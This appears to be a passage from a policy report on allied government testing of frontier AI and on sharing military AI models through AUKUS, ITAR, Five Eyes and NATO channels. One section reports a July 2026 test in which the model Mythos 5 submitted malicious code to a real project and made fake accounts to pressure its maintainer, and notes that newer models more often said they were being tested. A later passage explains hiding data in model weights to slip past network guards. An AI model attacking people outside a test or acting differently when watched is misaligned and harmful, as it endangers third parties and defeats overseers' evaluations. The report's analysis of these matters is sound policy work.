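OpenAI had already given both models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", and AISI says its result supports that rating. Confirmation from a body that doesn't sell the models is useful, particularly to allied governments that cannot run the test themselves.

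Comparing models over time may be more valuable than any single result. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat AISI's small, weakly defended network, and by December two models had beaten the hardest one. AISI can track that change only if it gets each important model and can run it with the safeguards off. If a hold like September's lasted long enough for AISI to miss a model, AISI could not tell when an ability first appeared.

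### The July 2026 test and who answers for it

AISI's access has also caused trouble for outsiders. In the most serious case from its July cyber test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

AISI and Anthropic both published investigations in October. AISI replayed the scenario in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The behaviour is therefore hard to explain as a misunderstanding about whether the target was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour might not carry over to real use.

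Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". It also records that the model had internet access during the test and that cyber safeguards were turned off. The model chose the attack, but people at the two organisations had created the conditions that allowed it to reach someone outside the test.

The Network's third exercise had handled the same problem differently, using only simulated tools, partly to avoid real-world effects. This kept outsiders safe, but some agents identified the environment as simulated, and one wrote out a fake identity while advising that such exercises be used responsibly. Agents are less likely to detect a more realistic test. AISI's July test was more realistic because it used a live internet connection, but it exposed people who had never agreed to take part.

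#### If somebody had suffered a loss

AISI is part of the British government, so a victim abroad might have to sue a foreign state. In England, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government over wrongs by its staff, but the victim would still have to prove that AISI was careless and that its carelessness caused a loss the law recognises.

An American victim would find it harder to sue at home, because American law gives foreign governments broad immunity. There is an exception for some injuries in the United States, but courts have read it narrowly. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an American's lawsuit accusing Ethiopia of putting spyware on his home computer. The court held that the exception didn't apply because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. A lawsuit over a test that AISI controlled from London could face the same difficulty.

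The victim could instead sue the developer, Anthropic. Anthropic could answer that AISI had chosen the target environment and the internet connection, while AISI could answer that it had not told the model to attack anyone. The victim would then be caught between two organisations that knew far more about the test.

Governments could agree in advance who is responsible for accidents during testing. The tester controls the connection, so it is the natural party to warn and compensate a victim first. It could then recover some of the money from the developer if the developer knew about the behaviour that caused the harm and didn't disclose it. The UK-Canada announcement proposes coordinated evaluations but doesn't assign responsibility for accidents. Agreeing beforehand is even more important when one country supplies the task, a second runs the model and a third reviews the transcripts, as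 in the Network's exercises.

After the incident, American officials can fairly ask how AISI contains its tests. But the incident is a poor reason to exclude only foreign testers, because OpenAI's own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test that same month.

### Why the riskiest tests are the hardest to share

The Network's three exercises relied mainly on public benchmarks and open-weight models, and none covered biological or chemical weapons. These limits made cooperation possible among ten members with very different relations to Washington. They also mean that the exercises are good evidence that members can share methods, but almost no evidence about whether they can share unreleased models.

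The Canadian institute has argued for as much openness as possible about what an evaluation is for and how it works, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the Canadian proposal, evaluators would still withhold test questions about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, as well as details of successful jailbreaks, to prevent misuse and keep the tests valid.

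It is still unclear which allies may see the withheld material. Britain and Canada will use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, but only four of the Network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes, so the other six would need another route. Testing under mutual secrecy could let some of them use dangerous questions on a model without exposing the questions, but the allies would still have to decide who may read the results.

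### A record of fixes and duplicated effort

Developers and institutes could measure the value of allied testing by keeping a shared log of weaknesses. Each entry would need the date, the finder, the severity, whether the developer or another institute already knew about the weakness, and when the developer fixed it. It should also record how many staff days the finder spent and whether the discovery depended on something particular to one country, such as a language or knowledge of a local fraud. A trusted third party could publish totals without describing any unfixed weakness.

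The overlap between two testers' findings can be used to estimate how many weaknesses there are in total. If one tester finds *n*₁ weaknesses, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, a rough estimate of the total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

Suppose CAISI finds 20 weaknesses in a model and AISI finds 15. If 12 are the same, the estimated total is 25. Together they have found 23, but AISI has added only three, so much of its effort duplicated CAISI's. If only three are the same, the estimated total is 100. AISI has then added 12, and a third tester would probably find many more.

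The estimate assumes the two teams work independently and every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. The teams should therefore compare severe weaknesses separately, and exchange results only after both have finished.

If the White House insists on American testing first, there is a simpler way to measure what AISI's testing adds. CAISI would finish its review, the developer would fix the faults CAISI found, and AISI would then test the repaired model. Any serious weakness AISI found would be one the American review had missed, unless the repairs had introduced it. After a few models, officials in Washington could use a log of these findings to count the serious weaknesses they miss when they exclude AISI.

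## How well military and intelligence channels carry AI

Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive AI findings through Five Eyes channels, and the AUKUS partners already train military AI models together. Allied armed forces and intelligence agencies have exchanged secrets since the Second World War, with vetted staff and criminal penalties for leaks. But they wrote their rules for documents and equipment, and some are hard to apply to a trained model.

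### How allies share classified documents

Two governments that want to share secrets usually begin with a security agreement. Each promises to protect the other's secrets about as well as its own, to use them only for agreed purposes and not to pass them on without permission. Britain and the United States signed theirs in 1961. Such agreements also match up the two countries' classification levels, which reflect how much damage a leak would do. The match isn't always exact. Britain, for example, dropped its Confidential level in 2014, while the United States kept one. A security agreement sets the terms for sharing once an official has decided to share, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do so.

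Each government vets its own people. When a British engineer visits an American laboratory, the British government confirms the engineer's clearance, and the laboratory normally accepts it without repeating the checks. This arrangement works less well for people who move abroad for a job. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) lists clearances among the barriers to moving staff between the AUKUS countries. The engineering firm Mott MacDonald told the committee that experts can lose their clearance while supporting a partner country and then have to reapply before they can do useful work at home. In April the committee gave the government six months to produce a plan for recognising or continuing clearances.

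A releasability marking shows which countries may receive a document. An American report marked "REL TO USA, AUS, GBR" can go to Australia and Britain, while one marked "NOFORN" cannot go to any foreigner. Britain and Australia have their own "eyes only" markings.

The country that produced the information also controls who else can see it, under a rule known as originator control. If Australia gives the United States a report and Canada wants to see it, the United States has to ask Australia first. The rule makes governments more willing to share, because they don't lose control of their secrets by sharing them once. But when a report draws on several countries' secrets, any of them can refuse. If each country independently agreed to 80% of requests, a request to share a report that draws on three countries' secrets would succeed about half the time, and one that draws on ten countries'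 secrets about 11% of the time.

Classified networks are separate from the internet and often from each other. Where two connect, a gateway called a guard inspects each file. It compares the file's marking with what the receiving network is allowed to hold, checks the format, searches for forbidden words or hidden code, and records the transfer. A person may also have to read and approve the file. Some gateways use a data diode, hardware that carries data in only one direction, so a secret network can take in material without a physical path for its own secrets to leave.

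### Why a trained model is hard to mark

A new report based on classified sources normally has to carry the strictest markings from those sources. Suppose the AUKUS partners trained a model on three collections of recordings to recognise submarines by sound, and applied the same rule to it.

| Owner of the recordings | Countries that may have them |
|---|---|
| United States | United States, United Kingdom, Australia |
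| United Kingdom | United Kingdom, United States |
| Australia | Australia, United States |

Only the United States appears in every row, so only it could have the model. Britain and Australia would have supplied two-thirds of the collections and received nothing in return.

The rule looks too strict here, because a model that answers "probably a submarine" reveals much less than the recordings it was trained on. But treating the model as a new product with no trace of its sources would be too lax. In 2017 Shokri and colleagues showed that someone who can only query a model can often work out whether a particular record was in its training data. A country that received the submarine model could test it on recordings of one vessel, and unusually confident answers might reveal that an ally had once followed that vessel closely enough to record it. A language model trained on intelligence reports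 would be riskier, because it could repeat whole passages from them.

Ownership of a jointly built model is just as unclear. If Britain supplies the original model, Australia the recordings used to retrain it and the United States the computers, each can reasonably claim to be the originator. If Australia later withdraws its permission, the partners can delete a report based on its recordings, but the only reliable way to remove the recordings from the model is to train it again without them.

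Models are also hard to check with guards. A reviewer can read a ten-page report but not a file of 100 million numbers. Someone could use the least significant bit of each number to hide 12.5 megabytes, enough for about two million words of text, with little effect on the model. Rounding the numbers would destroy the hidden text but would not remove anything the model had learned from secret data, and no guard can reliably search for that. Files in some older model formats can also run hidden code when opened, although formats that contain only numbers avoid this.

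The partners have a few ways around these problems. They can train a shared model on unclassified material and let it look up secret documents as it answers, showing each user only what that user may see. This keeps the secrets in marked files and out of the model's weights. It suits a chatbot for analysts but not a submarine detector, which has to learn from secret recordings. For a detector, each country could train a small add-on to a common model and mark the add-on as its own. Federated learning lets each country keep its recordings at home, but the partners still have to decide who owns the combined model and how to mark it.

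The simplest answer is for governments to agree in advance who owns a joint model and where it may go. Australia, Britain and the United States signed an arrangement in 2024 that could do this for what they call resilient and autonomous AI technologies. The British defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament in June 2026 that its scope includes joint development, better reliability and systems that work together (Pollard, 2026, *AUKUS*). His description doesn't mention ownership or onward sharing.

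### What the AUKUS partners have exchanged

AUKUS has two parts, called pillars. Pillar I will supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and Pillar II covers other advanced technology, including AI.

The AUKUS partners held their first AI trial in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England, where drones searched for military vehicles. The drones included Britain's Blue Bear Ghost and Australia's Insitu CT220 (Breaking Defense, 2023). Teams from the three countries built the detection models together, updated them to recognise new targets and shared the results. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) adds that the teams retrained models during flight and exchanged them between different countries' drones. This is the clearest public evidence that allies can pass each other a working model and use it immediately.

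Later that year Britain supplied algorithms that processed data aboard American maritime patrol aircraft, a first according to the UK government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS*. In another trial, TORVICE, Australia attacked British and American robotic vehicles with lasers, electronic jamming and satellite navigation interference during missions. This trial tested the vehicles more than the sharing of AI between allies, and the UK government expected the results to make the vehicles more resilient.

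In 2024 the partners took the work to Project Convergence, a large American-led military experiment. A joint team retrained AI and installed it on drones from all three countries, according to the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. The drones then looked for targets for simulated strikes. Kimberly Sablon, the American official responsible for trusted AI, told the Australian Department of Defence (2024) that the coalition is stronger now that its AI no longer learns from American operational data alone. Her argument makes sense, because a detector trained only on sound from one ocean may do badly in another.

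#### Listening for submarines

The project closest to regular use concerns the P-8A, a patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. It drops sonobuoys, floating microphones that listen for submarines. The partners jointly developed algorithms to help the crew pick out the few sounds that matter. In March 2025 they tested new versions against each other during an American naval exercise. In July an Australian P-8A carried the algorithms during Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) quotes the officer responsible for the AI's ethical use, who called it "a helper, not a decider".

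Britain helped develop the algorithms but had not yet flown them on its own P-8s by June 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Boeing P-8*, said the Royal Air Force planned to do so and was meanwhile getting data and lessons from its partners' flights. Those data and lessons are useful, but three years after Upavon this still falls well short of routine exchange.

The partners are also building an "AI Toolbox" for training, retraining and sharing models quickly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026) says they have tested early versions at the British Army's Warfighting Experiment.

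| Date | Where | What the partners shared | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Upavon, England | Detection models, retrained in flight and exchanged between drones | Success, no figures |
| Late 2023 | American patrol aircraft | British algorithms | They processed the data, no figures |
| 2024 | Project Convergence, United States | Models that a joint team retrained for three countries' drones | Less time to identify targets, no figures |
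| March 2025 | American naval exercise | Competing versions of the submarine algorithms | No scores |
| July 2025 | Talisman Sabre, Australia | Submarine algorithms on an Australian P-8A | Faster than human operators, no figures |
| March 2026 | Salisbury Plain, England | Mission and sensor data through a shared command hub | No figures |

The evidence in the last column is weak. An algorithm could be "faster than human operators" and still mistake whales for submarines. Judging the detector would require knowing how many submarines it found and how many false alarms it raised, compared with a crew listening to the same recordings. Officials may have these numbers and good reason to keep them secret, because an enemy could use them to learn which submarines are hard to hear. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the shared models work better than national ones would.

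Official accounts also often claim firsts. The British government called the 2024 trial the first use of autonomy and AI sensing in a real-time military environment, and the Ministry of Defence later said Talisman Sabre 2025 achieved the "first-ever integration of AI-enabled autonomous systems". Both claims may be true in a narrow sense, but the frequency of such claims suggests that the partners do not yet exchange models routinely.

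The UK Parliament's Defence Committee called progress on AUKUS Pillar II "inadequate" and wanted plans to admit more countries put on hold. According to the UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs*, committee members complained that the government couldn't point to any technology in use at scale.

### The American arms-export exemption

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) normally require American companies to get a State Department licence to export military technology. Dual-use items fall under separate Commerce Department rules. Since September 2024, an exemption in section 126.7 of ITAR has let companies and government bodies in the three AUKUS countries send each other many military items without a licence.

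Three main conditions apply. Everyone involved must be eligible, which for a British or Australian company means joining a list of authorised users that the governments have vetted. The transfer must stay within the three countries, though the final rule of December 2025 added a separate exemption for some equipment that supports their forces elsewhere. The item must also not be on the Excluded Technology List.

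DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026) explains that contractors can use the overseas exemption only if they work with or alongside those forces, and that the final rule did not change the excluded list.

The exemption also covers classified items. A related provision partly solves the clearance problem by letting British and Australian dual nationals handle these items if they hold a clearance from any of the three governments at least equivalent to Secret.

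#### How much companies use it

More than 700 British and Australian organisations had become authorised users by the end of 2025, according to the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025). The department also checked three months of licence requests for the two countries against the list of items excluded from the exemption. About 18% concerned items on the list, and the department processed those in 16.6 days on average.

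These figures show who could use the exemption and for what, but not how often anyone does, and some listed organisations may never have used it. The 18% is a share of requests, so a request for a crucial sonar component counts as much as one for a box of spare parts. The exemption also doesn't cover government-to-government sales, which a State Department official said in 2023 made up the "vast majority" of American defence trade with Australia. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) reports that the department isn't changing the process for those sales.

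Companies appear to have been slow to use the exemption. In September 2025 researchers and British politicians said firms were still cautious, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS-ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025). In February 2026 senior American and Australian officials exchanged letters urging companies to use exemptions "rather than defaulting to licence applications". The Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising the AUKUS licence-free environment to support projects under AUKUS [and GWEO]* states that the letters changed no laws. Two months later the Defence Committee was still asking for more British companies, especially small ones, to use the exemption. Their caution is understandable, because a company that misreads the excluded list may break American arms law, whereas applying for a licence delays it by only a few weeks.

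#### Where AI falls on the excluded list

According to the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024), the department first proposed to exclude some source code from the exemption but then dropped that entry, which helps AI developers. The list still excludes certain underwater acoustic systems that detect and identify submarines, along with directly related technical data. It also excludes some classified equipment for gathering electronic intelligence, and technology for feeding NSA data into that equipment needs a case-by-case review of what the United States can release. A model that learns from such equipment could fall under the same entries, so the exemption may not cover the AI most worth sharing.

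Greenwalt and Corben made this complaint about the whole scheme in *AUKUS enablers* in 2024, before the scheme took effect. They estimated that the reforms would free 70 to 80% of defence trade between the three countries from licensing, but warned of a free-trade zone that was "AUKUS by country, but not by technology".

The AI trials probably don't depend on this exemption. A separate one, section 126.4, covers transfers under cooperation agreements between the Pentagon and foreign governments, and the 2024 AI arrangement looks like such an agreement. If so, the trials show what three defence ministries can do together under a special arrangement, but provide little evidence about whether an Australian company can send a model to a British one.

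Under ITAR, anything an authorised user makes from American technical data received under the exemption stays subject to American re-export rules. A British company that trained a model on such data would therefore need American permission, or another exemption, to send the model to France. ITAR gives Britain no matching control over what American companies make from British data, so Britain would have to get that control through its own export rules or a contract.

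### AI's place in the first joint project

In May 2026 the three defence ministers announced Pillar II's first "signature project", equipment for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. Neither the ministers' statement, in the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026), nor the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Pillar II Signature Project* mentions AI in connection with the project. The vehicles will almost certainly need some AI, because they have no crew and are often out of radio contact, but even after three years of AI trials the partners did not present it as more than a component.

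The plan is also more cautious about sharing than the trials were. Each country will first develop its own payloads, such as sensors or weapons, which the others can fit to their vehicles, and joint development will come later. With sealed payloads, Britain can use an Australian sensor without learning how its software works. This avoids most of the questions about mixing the countries' secrets, but it also loses most of the benefits of pooling their data.

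The excluded list could slow even this project. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* (2026) points out that the list covers classified payloads for such vehicles, so the project's most sensitive work might need ordinary licences. The ministers promised to narrow the list but had not published an amendment by the start of June.

### Five Eyes and NATO

The Five Eyes grew out of a 1946 agreement between British and American codebreakers, which both governments published in 2010. Each side had to share the products of its work, such as decrypted messages, unless both agreed to an exception, but could withhold methods and techniques by notifying the other. An AI model is hard to classify under these rules because it is both a product of intelligence work and a method for doing more of it. Nobody outside the agencies knows how they treat models today.

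The Five Eyes alliance has published little of substance on frontier AI. On 22 June 2026 the five countries' cyber agencies warned that frontier AI models would transform cyber attack and defence within months. Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) described the three-page statement as "light on details" and mostly a repetition of standard advice. The agencies urged defenders to use AI, but at the time the Commerce Department's order barred defenders in four of the five countries from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, despite their membership in the alliance.

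The encryption warning that the United States passed to Britain through classified channels shows these channels at their best, because they were built to carry short warnings about dangerous discoveries. It offers little evidence about whether they can carry a model.

NATO has to connect many more countries. Its 32 members keep their own networks and join them for an operation by following common standards, an approach called Federated Mission Networking that grew out of the war in Afghanistan. Two NATO standards help control what passes between the networks. STANAG 4774 defines a machine-readable label for a file's classification and the countries that may see it, and STANAG 4778 describes how to attach the label so that a guard can detect tampering. A model file can carry such a label as easily as a photograph can, but the standards don't help officials decide which classification and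 countries to put on it.

NATO has mostly handled AI by buying a shared system. In March 2025 it acquired a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters. The system combines intelligence and other battlefield data for commanders. Staff from many countries can use one installation under NATO's rules, and no country has to give another its model. This resembles remote access to a civilian frontier model, except that NATO's own command controls the system's users. NATO still depends on an American supplier for updates.

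### Whether civilian frontier AI could use these channels

The military arrangements have features that civilian AI exchange lacks. Hurel wants governments to publish what a trusted partner must do to qualify, and the ITAR exemption comes close to meeting that standard. It has published conditions, a vetting process and a list of exclusions that the State Department has promised to review every year for its first five years. An Australian company can therefore find out whether it qualifies, while ENISA could not find out its own status in civilian AI exchange during the summer of 2026.

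Canada also offers a precedent for losing trust and regaining it. In 1999, the United States removed some items from Canada's long-standing ITAR exemption after finding unauthorised exports. Canada tightened its controls, and the United States widened the exemption again in 2001. Unlike most of the governments cut off from Fable 5, Canada knew what it had to fix.

But military allies mainly exchange things that a government owns or has paid for. AISI wants models that belong to companies, which have customers and rivals to consider. Classification could protect AISI's test questions and findings, but it would not give the British government a right to Anthropic's weights. The models also do very different jobs. A detector on a drone performs one task, and most of its risk lies in what it reveals about its training data. A frontier model can write an attack on a bank, so the risk lies in what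 the recipient asks it to do. Releasability markings cover who may have something, but much less of how an authorised person may use it.

Licensing could also be too slow. The State Department took 16.6 days to process licences for excluded items, which is quick for an arms licence but about as long as the September interruption to AISI's access. Governments would therefore need to approve a class of models in advance.

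Sharing only within AUKUS would leave out many of the countries that do the testing, since only three of the Network's ten members belong to it. The State Department declined to bring Canada into the new exemption, noting that Congress had not included it, and rejected a proposal for a general licence to re-export unclassified items to NATO and Five Eyes partners. Secrecy rules would also make it harder to check results. The Network's institutes found Singapore's scoring error by exchanging code and logs, which would have been harder if they had first needed each originator's permission.

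None of these arrangements would have prevented the cutoffs. Squire Patton Boggs notes that in April 2024 the Commerce Department removed many licence requirements for dual-use exports to Australia and Britain. Two years later, the department's letter to Anthropic still covered both countries. The United States also reduced the intelligence it gave New Zealand in 1985, after a dispute over visits by nuclear-armed ships. Military alliances offer useful practices for civilian exchange, such as vetting, markings and a published list of exclusions, but they do little to guarantee access.

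### What routine exchange would look like

The AUKUS governments could publish a few totals without revealing how well they can detect submarines. They could report how many models each partner sent and received in a year outside exercises, how many days passed between the end of a model's training and its first use by a partner, and how often an owner refused to let a model be shared further. A dozen updates a year that reached all three countries' P-8s within days would be good evidence that the channel works, while one update a year, installed by a visiting team for an exercise, would suggest that it is still a demonstration.

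The partners should also test whether pooling data helps. They could train one submarine detector on each of the three countries' recordings and a fourth on all of them, then test all four on the same recordings, none of which had been used to train any of them. If the detectors were set to the same false-alarm rate, about 300 submarine passes would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 80% from one of 70%. The governments could publish the size of the improvement and keep the rates secret.

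For civilian AI, the most useful trial would involve a company-owned model. An American developer could install an unreleased frontier model on a classified network that AISI can reach, under a marking that both governments accept, and update it for a year. The governments would have to record whether each version arrived in time to test before launch, whether AISI could publish anything useful afterwards, and whether access continued during the first dispute between Washington and London over something else.
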